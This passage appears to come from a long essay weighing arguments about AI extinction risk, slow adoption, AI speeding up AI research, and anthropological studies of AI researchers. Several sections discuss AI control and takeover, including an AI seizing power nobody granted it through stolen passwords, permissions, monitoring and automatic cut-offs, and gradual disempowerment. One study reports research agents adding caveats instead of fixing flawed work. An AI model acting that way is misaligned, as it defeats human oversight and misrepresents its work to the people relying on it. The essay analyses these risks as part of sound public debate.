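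The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to whole jobs. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for the best models of a few weeks earlier. That rise is very hard to reconcile with a long delay between passing exams and doing useful work. But a freelance project comes with a clear brief and requires no change in the client's organisation, so the index measures what AI could do for firms, not how many firms use it that way.

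Employment data are harder to interpret. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the two organizations list AI as a possible cause. AI can't be the whole cause, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was only five months old and could not do much office work unaided. If AI explains even half of the gap, though, it has already affected work faster than electricity did in its early decades.

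Software is the clearest counterexample. Programmers at the leading labs, where AI now writes most of the code, have reorganised their daily work in about two years. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and not their quality. The paper also reports that engineers now direct and review the work while Anthropic's model, Claude, does much of the writing.

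Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly call programming a special case. Programmers like new tools, no regulator has to approve their methods, and a computer can test much of their output. Other occupations will probably take longer to adopt AI. But programming is also the one occupation where the speed of adoption affects how quickly AI itself improves, so this exception is a problem for their argument.

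### Power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think people worry too much about how intelligent AI might become and too little about power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A modern surgeon is no cleverer by nature than a surgeon of 1800 but can do far more with anaesthetics, scanners and a trained team. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to human power, and an AI system gains power of its own only so far as people grant it, for example by giving it access to a bank account.

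The distinction is useful because it lets people control access separately. The proposed controls include giving each system only the permissions its task requires, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. But the distinction doesn't cover the third link in the extinction claim, in which an AI takes power nobody granted it, for instance by using stolen passwords. Slow adoption limits the power people hand over, but it limits theft only indirectly, by leaving fewer connected machines to steal from.

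For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, or preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. The main alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands. Narayanan argues that nonproliferation concentrates power in companies and governments and makes any shock more sudden. For example, if ten thousand people can already use AI to look for flaws in hospital software, hospitals have time to fix them before a much stronger system appears. But if three companies keep this ability secret and thieves steal it from one of them, all hospitals face the threat at once without having prepared for it.

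The argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, which are frequent and mostly survivable. It is weaker for engineered pathogens, where attackers may need months and defenders years, and weakest for extinction, because recovery is impossible. Resilience can still reduce the risk of extinction by stopping smaller disasters from growing.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the evidence on adoption from the question of whether AI is safe, although the two are easy to conflate. In their 2025 guide, they explain that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument was that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so isn't particularly hard. They revised their views on safety in September 2026.

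### Narayanan's condition

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that their framework would still apply even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on an AI system's power come from laws, supply chains and other people's decisions, and a better technical design doesn't remove those limits.

Narayanan (2026) was more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He added that he wasn't very worried about it, because nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everybody out of work.

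That is probably true of work. But the condition means that critics of the extinction claim who rely on slow diffusion also need evidence that self-improvement is far off. The word "discontinuity" may also mislead. If AI research went twice as fast one year, three times as fast the next and five times as fast the year after, there would be no sudden break, but institutions would still have much less time to adapt than the history of electricity suggests.

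### Can AI do AI research?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, ran one of the most careful tests so far in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the use of AI models and further credit for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if for a leading conference.

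They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's members, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents showed poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

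Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers is a very small sample and that the graders knew an AI had written them. A second run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on one of the questions, failed in much the same way. Perhaps the most important limitation, which they also mention, is that nobody outside AI companies knows how much AI progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. It could depend mostly on steadily improving results on a known measure, which agents already do well.

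Newer models have done better on parts of the problem. *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark from October 2026, tested nine agents on the questions behind 15 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met all the research integrity requirements on 11 of the papers, compared with 6 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for six of the other agents. Almost all the 135 submissions still scored zero under the strictest grading, partly because 128 of them lacked a required file or record, such as a plan written before the experiments.

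In *TasteVal*, also from October, Jaffe and Sherburn tested judgement more directly by having Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for a fixed coding agent to run on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. The July agents seemed to lack this kind of judgement, though choosing the next experiment within a given task is easier than recognising that a whole project has gone wrong.

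Evidence from inside one company is more worrying still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about fifteen of its staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without that assistance.

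The estimate has weaknesses. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It is also based on tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't contradict Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents failed at tasks without clear answers.

Set beside Anthropic's own figures, it even gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Engineers merged eight times as much code, but the models improved only about twice as fast. As in the drug example, other steps must be holding the work back. If writing code were 57% of the job and went eight times faster, with everything else unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast:

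1 / (0.43 + 0.57/8) ≈ 2

The comparison is rough because lines of code overstate the gain and the two measurements cover different periods. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic defines this as progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in this study, notes that a naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration produces the next, would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the result several months ahead of the schedule in the AI 2027 scenario.

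One year of uncertain data is a weak basis for extrapolation, and the pace, having doubled, might hold steady as easily as double again. But Narayanan's condition is no longer hypothetical, because AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, and nobody has shown that the feedback will stay weak. The history of slow technologies is therefore a less reliable guide to the next few years than it was in April 2025.

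### Alexander and Williams on speed

In 2025, the writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, replied to the original essay by arguing that AI is not normal. Recursive self-improvement was central to his case, and he was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it. They responded by pointing to the same external limits, but this answer became weaker once Narayanan listed self-improvement as a possible exception.

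Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Alexander about how far AI could surpass people. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because sheer calculation helps less with these tasks than with chess. Alexander responds that there is no reason evolution on the African savanna would have brought humans to the limit of what is possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he missed their point, because human ability depends on tools and people can use AI too.

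They are right that a forecaster with a computer is different from a human living on the savanna. But the reply assumes that the person still contributes something. For some years, human chess players working with computers were stronger than computers alone, until the computers improved so much that the humans had little to add. If the same happened in forecasting, it would be odd to count the result as a gain in human ability.

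The philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to slow-adoption arguments but thinks people draw too much comfort from them. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he considers three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Each prediction combines a claim about the direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale. Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that the changes will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect. He thinks none of these arguments is decisive, so responsible sceptics have to allow that the enthusiasts may be right. He also cites forecasting results that favour the enthusiasts.

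The most important objection to the argument from slow adoption seems to be that delaying a danger from 2030 to 2050 does not remove it. The extra twenty years would help a great deal if people used them to improve alignment, write laws and learn from smaller accidents. But the estimate of risk falls only if they do so, which depends on institutions and can't be predicted from adoption curves.

Williams may concede slightly too much, because speed and direction aren't fully independent when some catastrophes require rapid change. A system that gained abilities over twenty years, among competitors and watchful governments, would have more trouble taking control than one that gained them in a month. Slow change therefore lowers the probability of a sudden takeover. It does much less to prevent the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't depend on surprise.

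### Who decides what is normal

Audrey Watters, a writer on the history of education technology, objects to calling AI "normal". In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) agrees that people who predict doom exaggerate what AI can do and dismiss society's ability to respond. But she thinks the word "normal" suggests another story of inevitability, in which technology moves towards progress and everybody else adapts. She wants people to ask who has the power to decide what counts as normal.

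She draws on *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble's account of automation in American factories after the Second World War. Engineers could automate a machine tool by recording a skilled machinist's movements and playing them back, or by numerical control, which ran on instructions that engineers wrote in an office. Noble argued that managers and the Air Force preferred numerical control partly because it took power away from the shop floor, and so it did not spread simply because it was the best method available.

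This is somewhat unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor. They reject determinism in their opening pages, and one of Narayanan's slides advises people to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". Watters's remark that AI still doesn't work as advertised is also harder to defend in a year when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. But she has identified a real gap in the theory. Diffusion curves show how quickly a technology spreads, but not who wanted it to spread. They count both the office worker who has to use AI and the executive who ordered it as adopters. And if the barriers to adoption are mostly rules, whoever can change the rules can remove the barriers, and AI companies have a lot of money to spend on trying.

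Narayanan and Kapoor have since tried to allow for changing institutions as well as defending them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which charts views by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They fault determinists, who take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. They equally fault those who treat existing professions and regulations as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They themselves take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

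A chart deserves some suspicion when its authors place themselves in the best corner. Someone can take bottlenecks seriously and still want to slow AI development, for instance because she has studied them and expects them to fail. The criticism of people who defend every existing procedure is fairer. Kapoor and colleagues return to medicine, where sceptics often end the discussion once they have identified clinical trials as the bottleneck. They would also ask whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

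That is sensible medical policy, but it is in tension with the argument from slow adoption. The delays that hold back AI's benefits also give people time to notice its faults, so each delay that reformers remove makes the reassuring history of electricity a little less relevant. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient at the same time, though they describe resilience as the most neglected part of managing AI's risks today.

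## Fieldwork among AI researchers

Mueller criticizes how computer scientists think, and the most direct way to check that criticism is to watch them at work. Anthropologists began doing this in the 1980s, when AI was a small field based mostly in universities.

### Forsythe among the knowledge engineers

From the mid-1980s into the 1990s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed American laboratories that built expert systems, programs meant to match a specialist, often a physician, by applying hundreds of if–then rules. A "knowledge engineer" got the rules by interviewing the specialist and turned the answers into code. Forsythe went to the laboratories' meetings, sat with the engineers and asked them what they were doing.

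*The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) reports that AI engineers used the word "work" very selectively. They applied it to writing programs and solving technical problems, but hardly to the meetings, email and computer maintenance that filled much of their day. As a result, they left these tasks out when describing their jobs.

The engineers were just as selective when they studied specialists. They asked a physician to explain her reasoning and paid little attention to what else she did, though a diagnosis may depend on a nurse's remark or on knowing which colleague to call. Builders of medical systems knew that physicians knew more than the programs contained, but they assumed the rest was more rules. Their programs could do well on familiar cases and fail badly just outside them, which people in the field called falling off the knowledge cliff. The engineers saw this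 as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought it came partly from their own unspoken idea of what knowledge is. Selbst and colleagues describe much the same omission, which they call the framing trap.

Forsythe also studied a project to build a program that would explain migraine to patients. The designers wanted to give patients more control, but the program mostly offered what neurologists thought patients ought to know.

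Her evidence that the engineers had this habit is stronger than her evidence that it caused the failures. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course, Roy puts more of the blame on the restrictive forms in which engineers had to write knowledge down. An engineer who fully appreciated the nurse's remark might still have had no way to record it in those forms.

### Suchman and the photocopier

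Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied the people who use machines rather than those who build them. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman 1985) disputes the view, then common in cognitive science, that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out. She videotaped people using a photocopier for the first time, with a help system that was supposed to guide them through jobs such as making double-sided copies of a bound document.

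According to a later summary, also titled *Plans and Situated Actions*, the system used every action it could detect to infer the user's plan, then interpreted the next action in light of that plan. If a user makes a copy, sees that it has come out wrong and starts again, the copier can't detect the bad page or her complaints about it. It registers only that she has repeated the first step, which it treats as the start of a new job, so it gives her the instructions for one. Looking back in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, Suchman said that people do make plans and refer to them, but that a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there".

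The users' trouble wasn't stupidity. One of the people Suchman filmed struggling to make two-sided copies was Allen Newell, a founder of AI.

Her study is indirect evidence about AI researchers, because she inferred the designers' assumptions from the machine they built. AI agents in 2026 are also much less like the copier, since they look at the result of each step before choosing the next. The people who supervise them may now be in the copier's position. An operator who sees only a log of an agent's actions has to guess what the agent is trying to do, and may interpret everything that follows based on a wrong guess.

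### Agre's notebook

Philip Agre took his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) describes how hard the change was. He had arrived at MIT knowing little beyond mathematics and computers. He often heard people in AI describe philosophy as a failed project and the social sciences as sterile, because neither had AI's precise methods. He had absorbed this outlook so completely that he read every text as an account of how some mechanism worked.

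While looking for a thesis topic, he began collecting real examples of planning from his own life. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, developed a method of writing down ordinary events, such as washing the dishes or taking out the rubbish, in as much detail as he could remember. In one entry, the cutlery kept sliding towards the waste disposal unit in the sink. He called small, recurring troubles like this hassles. Once he had a name for them, he began noticing them in other activities, and each one he wrote up raised questions he hadn't been looking for.

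After a couple of years of this, he no longer believed that people run their lives by plans. He thought they mostly respond to familiar surroundings as they go, but he could explain this to almost nobody. He turned to critics of AI, including Suchman and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who started him reading the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. At first he found both impenetrable because he was looking for a mechanism in their books. He made progress only when he stopped looking for one and read the books as descriptions of what everyday life is like.

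Agre's colleagues usually replied that if his ideas were so good, he should use them to write a program that solved problems better than anyone else's. He and Chapman tried. Their program, Pengi, played a video game by improvising, and other researchers widely cited their paper on it. Agre later decided that Pengi still relied on one of the assumptions he was attacking, because it had an overhead view of its whole world, which a person in a kitchen doesn't have.

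Part of the difficulty was that "planning" meant a specific technique when applied to programs but any orderly behaviour when applied to people. Someone who denied that people plan therefore seemed to be denying that their behaviour had any order. Agre wanted AI researchers to examine such words as part of their technical work. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reads this proposal as treating AI as a kind of philosophy in mathematical form, shaped by inherited metaphors.

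The word "goal" can change meaning in the same way in arguments about extinction. A researcher who uses it for both a chess program and Bostrom's agent may not notice that the step from one to the other needs evidence.

Agre's account is one man's memory of events up to fifteen years earlier, written after he had left the field. It is more credible because he is fair to his former colleagues. He points out that early AI programs were far more sophisticated than any previous mechanical account of the mind, so their builders had some reason for confidence. His story also suggests that the blindness comes from training and that people can unlearn it, though he needed several years and an unusually tolerant laboratory to do so.

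### Inside the AI safety community

In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began studying people who argue about whether AI could cause extinction, which Forsythe's engineers did not. Ahmed names Forsythe as a model. The group's paper, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), examines four sites of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that the AI safety community's recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follow the forums, take a job at an AI company, and then write posts that later students read.

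In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed described the interviews behind a related study of people working on alignment. She said most interviewees were "very earnest", and some did not consider themselves part of any movement. The community's members came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. She thought the community was less interdisciplinary than its reputation suggested and drew selectively on philosophy and geopolitics.

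*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses Ahmed's study to warn about intellectual monoculture, because members of the community Ahmed studied rely heavily on trust and reputation. Agreement among fifty people is strong evidence if they reached their conclusion independently, but if they all got it from the same three books, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the books.

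Ahmed is a critic as well as an observer. On the podcast she called the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt and said that institutions had fallen for hype. Her description of how the forums and careers work is useful even to readers who disagree with those criticisms, but her judgment of the quality of the ideas needs separate support.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, studied an overlapping group, the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good possible with each donation or career. The paper uses 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, plus 15 more on AI safety. One graduate student in computer science was not persuaded at first by the case for AI safety, which seemed to him at odds with his technical knowledge. He changed his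 mind after thinking about population ethics, which asks, among other things, how much the welfare of future people matters.

This is nearly the opposite of Mueller's account. The student was sceptical because he understood the mechanism, and moral philosophy changed his mind. But population ethics offers no evidence about how likely extinction is, so it should have changed only his view of how much a small risk matters.

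Another case in the same paper supports Mueller better. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Carlsmith later wrote his report, concluded in 2016 that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He was right that no discipline specialised in these risks, but Perrow, Vaughan and Sagan had already published decades of work on whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely, which is a large part of the question.

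Taillandier and colleagues also found plenty of doubt inside the movement. In an interview, a fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford hoped that the turn towards the far future was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult". People who voice such doubts are at least aware of the danger that Ahmed describes.

### Warnings from physicists and entrepreneurs

The claim also came from people who weren't technologists, and for some years they may have been its main source. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, uses a chronology of public statements to trace how AI came to look like an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Galanos argues that prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs did much to spread the idea, and that they had undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI.

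An early example appeared in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. The article warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote it with a computer scientist, whom a University of Nottingham chronology identifies as Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. So an AI researcher was involved in the warnings from the start, though he was not the most famous of the four.

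In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos asks which groups shape the meaning of the terms "AI" and "existential risk", using the method that Pinch and Bijker applied to the bicycle.

Galanos found that the people spreading the claim knew too little about AI, whereas Mueller found that they know little about anything except AI. Both could be right about different people and periods, since by 2023 the best-known signatories of the extinction statement were Hinton and Bengio, whose expertise in AI is well established. But a critic who makes both complaints needs to say whom each one applies to.

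In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that harm follows when people treat technical experts as authorities on social effects they have not studied. Galanos applies a similar standard to physicists who talk about AI. This standard has to apply to everyone, so a sociologist's opinion of what AI systems will be able to do in five years deserves no special weight either.

### True beliefs and common habits

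Fieldwork is a very good way to find out what a group takes for granted and whose knowledge it respects. No survey would have revealed that knowledge engineers didn't regard half their day as work, because nobody would have thought to ask. But watching how people came to a belief doesn't show whether it is true. The physicists at Los Alamos were isolated, intensely loyal to one another and convinced of their own importance, but they were right that the bomb would work.

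An observer in a few laboratories also cannot tell how common a habit is. Qureshi presents the journalist Jasmine Sun's reporting from Silicon Valley's parties and conferences, where Sun met someone who considered superintelligent AIs more worth preserving than people. Sun added that she didn't think this belief was common inside the AI companies.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 1% of them, or roughly twenty papers, studied people, and 0.8% drew on systems in actual use. Automated measurements were used in 93.8%, compared with 68.5% of papers on AI ethics. These figures strongly support the charge that the field neglects social context, at least in its academic publications. However, catastrophic risks, the field's main public justification, were also almost absent from the papers, so they are a poor guide to how its members think about extinction.

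Money may explain some of the neglect. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee lost a grant and had to drop a study of how people work with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Respondents in every discipline wanted to do more research with people, and they ranked lack of time as the biggest obstacle.

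Training matters too. Bo and colleagues asked how useful it would be to study people, as opposed to using methods such as automated benchmarks, for four different risks. For a serious present risk, researchers with a sociotechnical background favoured studying people by 0.74 points. The preference was 0.33 points smaller for future risks and 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. For a serious future risk such as extinction, the preference among technical researchers would therefore be

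0.74 − 0.33 − 0.32 = 0.09

which is close to indifference. Yet the disciplines hardly differed in how serious they considered each risk, and respondents placed human extinction among the more serious ones. In this sample, knowing more about society did not go with worrying less about extinction. The sample came mainly from a conference on safe and ethical AI, however, so it probably included few people who dismiss the risk.

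Interviews also have problems. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024 how an AI catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it. The questions changed as the interviews went on, so the answers are hard to count. The interviewer also asked participants for their own view of the world and told them not to defer to other people's opinions. That is a sensible way to get clear answers, but it hides how much researchers rely on other people's judgement, which is what Ahmed was trying to observe.

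### Laboratories that employ philosophers

Forsythe's findings only partly apply to today's AI companies. A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing, including nurses' memoirs, so it picks up much that no engineer thought to include. Engineers' omissions now matter more in testing, because a company can measure a model thoroughly and still know little about the hospital or ministry that will use it.

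The staff have changed as well. Google DeepMind employs Dafoe, Anthropic gave the philosopher Amanda Askell a leading part in shaping Claude's character, and OpenAI appointed a chief economist in 2024. At least some people in these companies are therefore likely to know about political economy, but hiring them does not necessarily change what the industry builds. Xerox employed Suchman and let her form a research group and hire others, while the industry kept building machines that guessed at people's plans. In her collected essays, *Studying Those Who Study Us*, Forsythe asks why computing firms hire anthropologists and what the anthropologists find there.

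Forsythe's engineers overestimated how well their programs would work outside the laboratory. If today's AI builders make the same mistake, they could overestimate or underestimate extinction risk. They would exaggerate how easily an AI could take over a government, but they would also be too confident that safeguards will hold.

The closest recent study of people in these companies is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It reports 40- to 60-minute interviews, held in August and September 2025, with a group that included at least seven research scientists at leading AI companies and four who had left such a company. Most participants considered the automation of AI research a severe and urgent risk, and the academics among them were more sceptical of explosive progress than the company scientists. The interviewers also asked how companies decide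 what to deploy, but what scientists are willing to say in an interview may differ from how their companies make these decisions.

To learn whether the philosophers and economists have any influence, an observer would have to be present when a company decides whether to release a model, and see what happens when one of them objects. Companies guard those meetings closely, though METR's weeks with Anthropic's internal data suggest that access may be possible.

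## Studies of who promotes the extinction claim and why

Most research on people who promote the extinction claim relies on public information about what they publish, who funds them and whom they know, because few outsiders attend their meetings.

### A review of 81 journal papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how well academics argue for the claim. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". The search returned 233 results, including 45 duplicates, and they kept 81 papers after screening the abstracts and then the full texts. At least two of them read each paper. They recorded how its authors defined AI and linked it to existential risk, how they handled timing and probability, and which social and material conditions they considered.

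Many of the papers treated consciousness, sentience or autonomy as the sign that an AI was beyond control, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire it. Calculations were very common. One author put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%, and two others suggested that agents built on language models could cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses look like measurements. Almost none of the papers discussed chips, investment, regulation or who owns the infrastructure. One exception compared uncontrollable AI to the corporate economy, which already pursues a single goal, a return on capital, and manipulates people better than any individual could.

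Bareis and colleagues chose these databases because they expected peer review to ensure good arguments, but they were disappointed by what they found. They conclude that the futures in these papers are mostly "wishful worries", a term they borrow for problems that would be nice to have, and that policymakers need not prioritize them.

The finding about missing social conditions is persuasive and is some of the best evidence for Mueller's charge. The review's verdict on the extinction claim is less secure. The review uses words like "many" and "almost no" instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether sentience mattered in 20 papers or 50. The review also states that it covers only journal articles, which excludes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the report Carlsmith wrote for a grantmaker. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which discusses economics and politics at length, came out after the search.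 The typical paper on almost any large question is weak, and a claim should be judged by its best arguments. The extinction claim doesn't require sentience, so its defenders can give up the papers that rely on sentience.

### Nordmann on nanotechnology

Part of this criticism predates the present debate. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann applied it to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Ethicists were then discussing brain implants and radically enhanced humans that nobody knew how to make. Nordmann examined sentences that begin "if this becomes possible" and end "then we must deal with the consequences". The first half leaves open whether the technology will ever exist, but by the second half the reader is debating what to do about it. He called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase that Bareis and colleagues quote. Nordmann thought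 ethicists should give their limited attention to what laboratories were actually doing.

Nordmann looks right so far, because nanotechnology has produced better coatings and drug delivery but very little of what the ethicists were debating. The example shows that clever people can discuss a technology for years as though it were coming when it isn't.

The obvious remedy is to put the "if" back by estimating how likely the technology is and multiplying, as Carlsmith did with his six premises. But Bareis and colleagues object to such numbers too, and prefer careful description that admits its limits. This is a problem for anyone who fears a distant danger, because a government deciding how much to spend on a threat needs some idea of whether the chance is nearer one in ten or one in a million, and description alone won't provide it.

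### Vinsel's word for a common mistake

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a company might announce software that reads emotions from faces, and a critic might then warn that managers will know what every employee feels. The warning makes the company look powerful and the critic look important, even though neither has checked whether the software works.

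Vinsel was largely criticising people in his own field. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* recounts that he returned to the subject in 2024, criticising progressive academics who denounce the harms of technology but prefer to study whatever is newest, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. A Vice podcast episode with Vinsel applied the idea to predictions of AI doom.

To accuse a critic of criti-hype is to say that they accepted a premise without checking it, so checking the premise fully answers the charge. A critic who warned in 2023 that AI agents could break into companies was relying heavily on the industry's claims, but one who gives the same warning after July 2026 can cite the Hugging Face case as evidence.

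### Coxon's resignation and Seymour's essay

In September 2026 the extinction claim reached a far larger audience than the one-sentence statement had. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, not fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

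Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon's post had 159 million views, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026).

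Richard Seymour's response in Jacobin, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called this criti-hype. Seymour has no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and he notes that people in the industry have been saying it for years. His explanation for why anyone would build something they think might kill everyone is that "the risk is the justification": if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. Fear of what Google might do with DeepMind was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015.

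This argument is much better than the usual one about cynical executives, and it fits Dafoe's account of competition. It explains why warnings and investment have grown together. But it would explain this conduct equally well whether the danger was real or imaginary.

Seymour needs a separate argument to show that the danger is imaginary. He claims that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does, and that people who predict doom first use "goal" to describe regular behaviour and then treat it as an inner cause. People do make this shift, as Agre found with the word "plan". But Seymour's objection has the same weakness as Mueller's, because a machine without goals can still do harm, just as a thermostat wired backwards will overheat a house.

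Other writers on the left disagreed with Seymour. A week earlier in the same magazine, Jacobin, Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) had argued that AI does pose existential risks and that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, concluded that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. Others took Seymour's side. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) presents the threat of apocalypse as a way to misdirect opposition and regulation, and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings also advertise the technology's power. All these writers distrust the companies but disagree about whether AI is dangerous, so their distrust can't settle that question.

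### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look for the claim's source in ideas that are older than the companies. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, which Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defines roughly as follows:

- **Transhumanism** holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves, with much longer lives, new senses or greater intelligence.
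- **Extropianism** adds that they should settle space and create, or become, minds very unlike present human ones.
- **Singularitarianism** is the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, is close to extropianism.
- **Rationalism** here means the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better, and has little to do with the philosophical school of that name.
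- **Effective altruism** uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- **Longtermism** treats the effect of present actions on the far future as one of the most important considerations in ethics.

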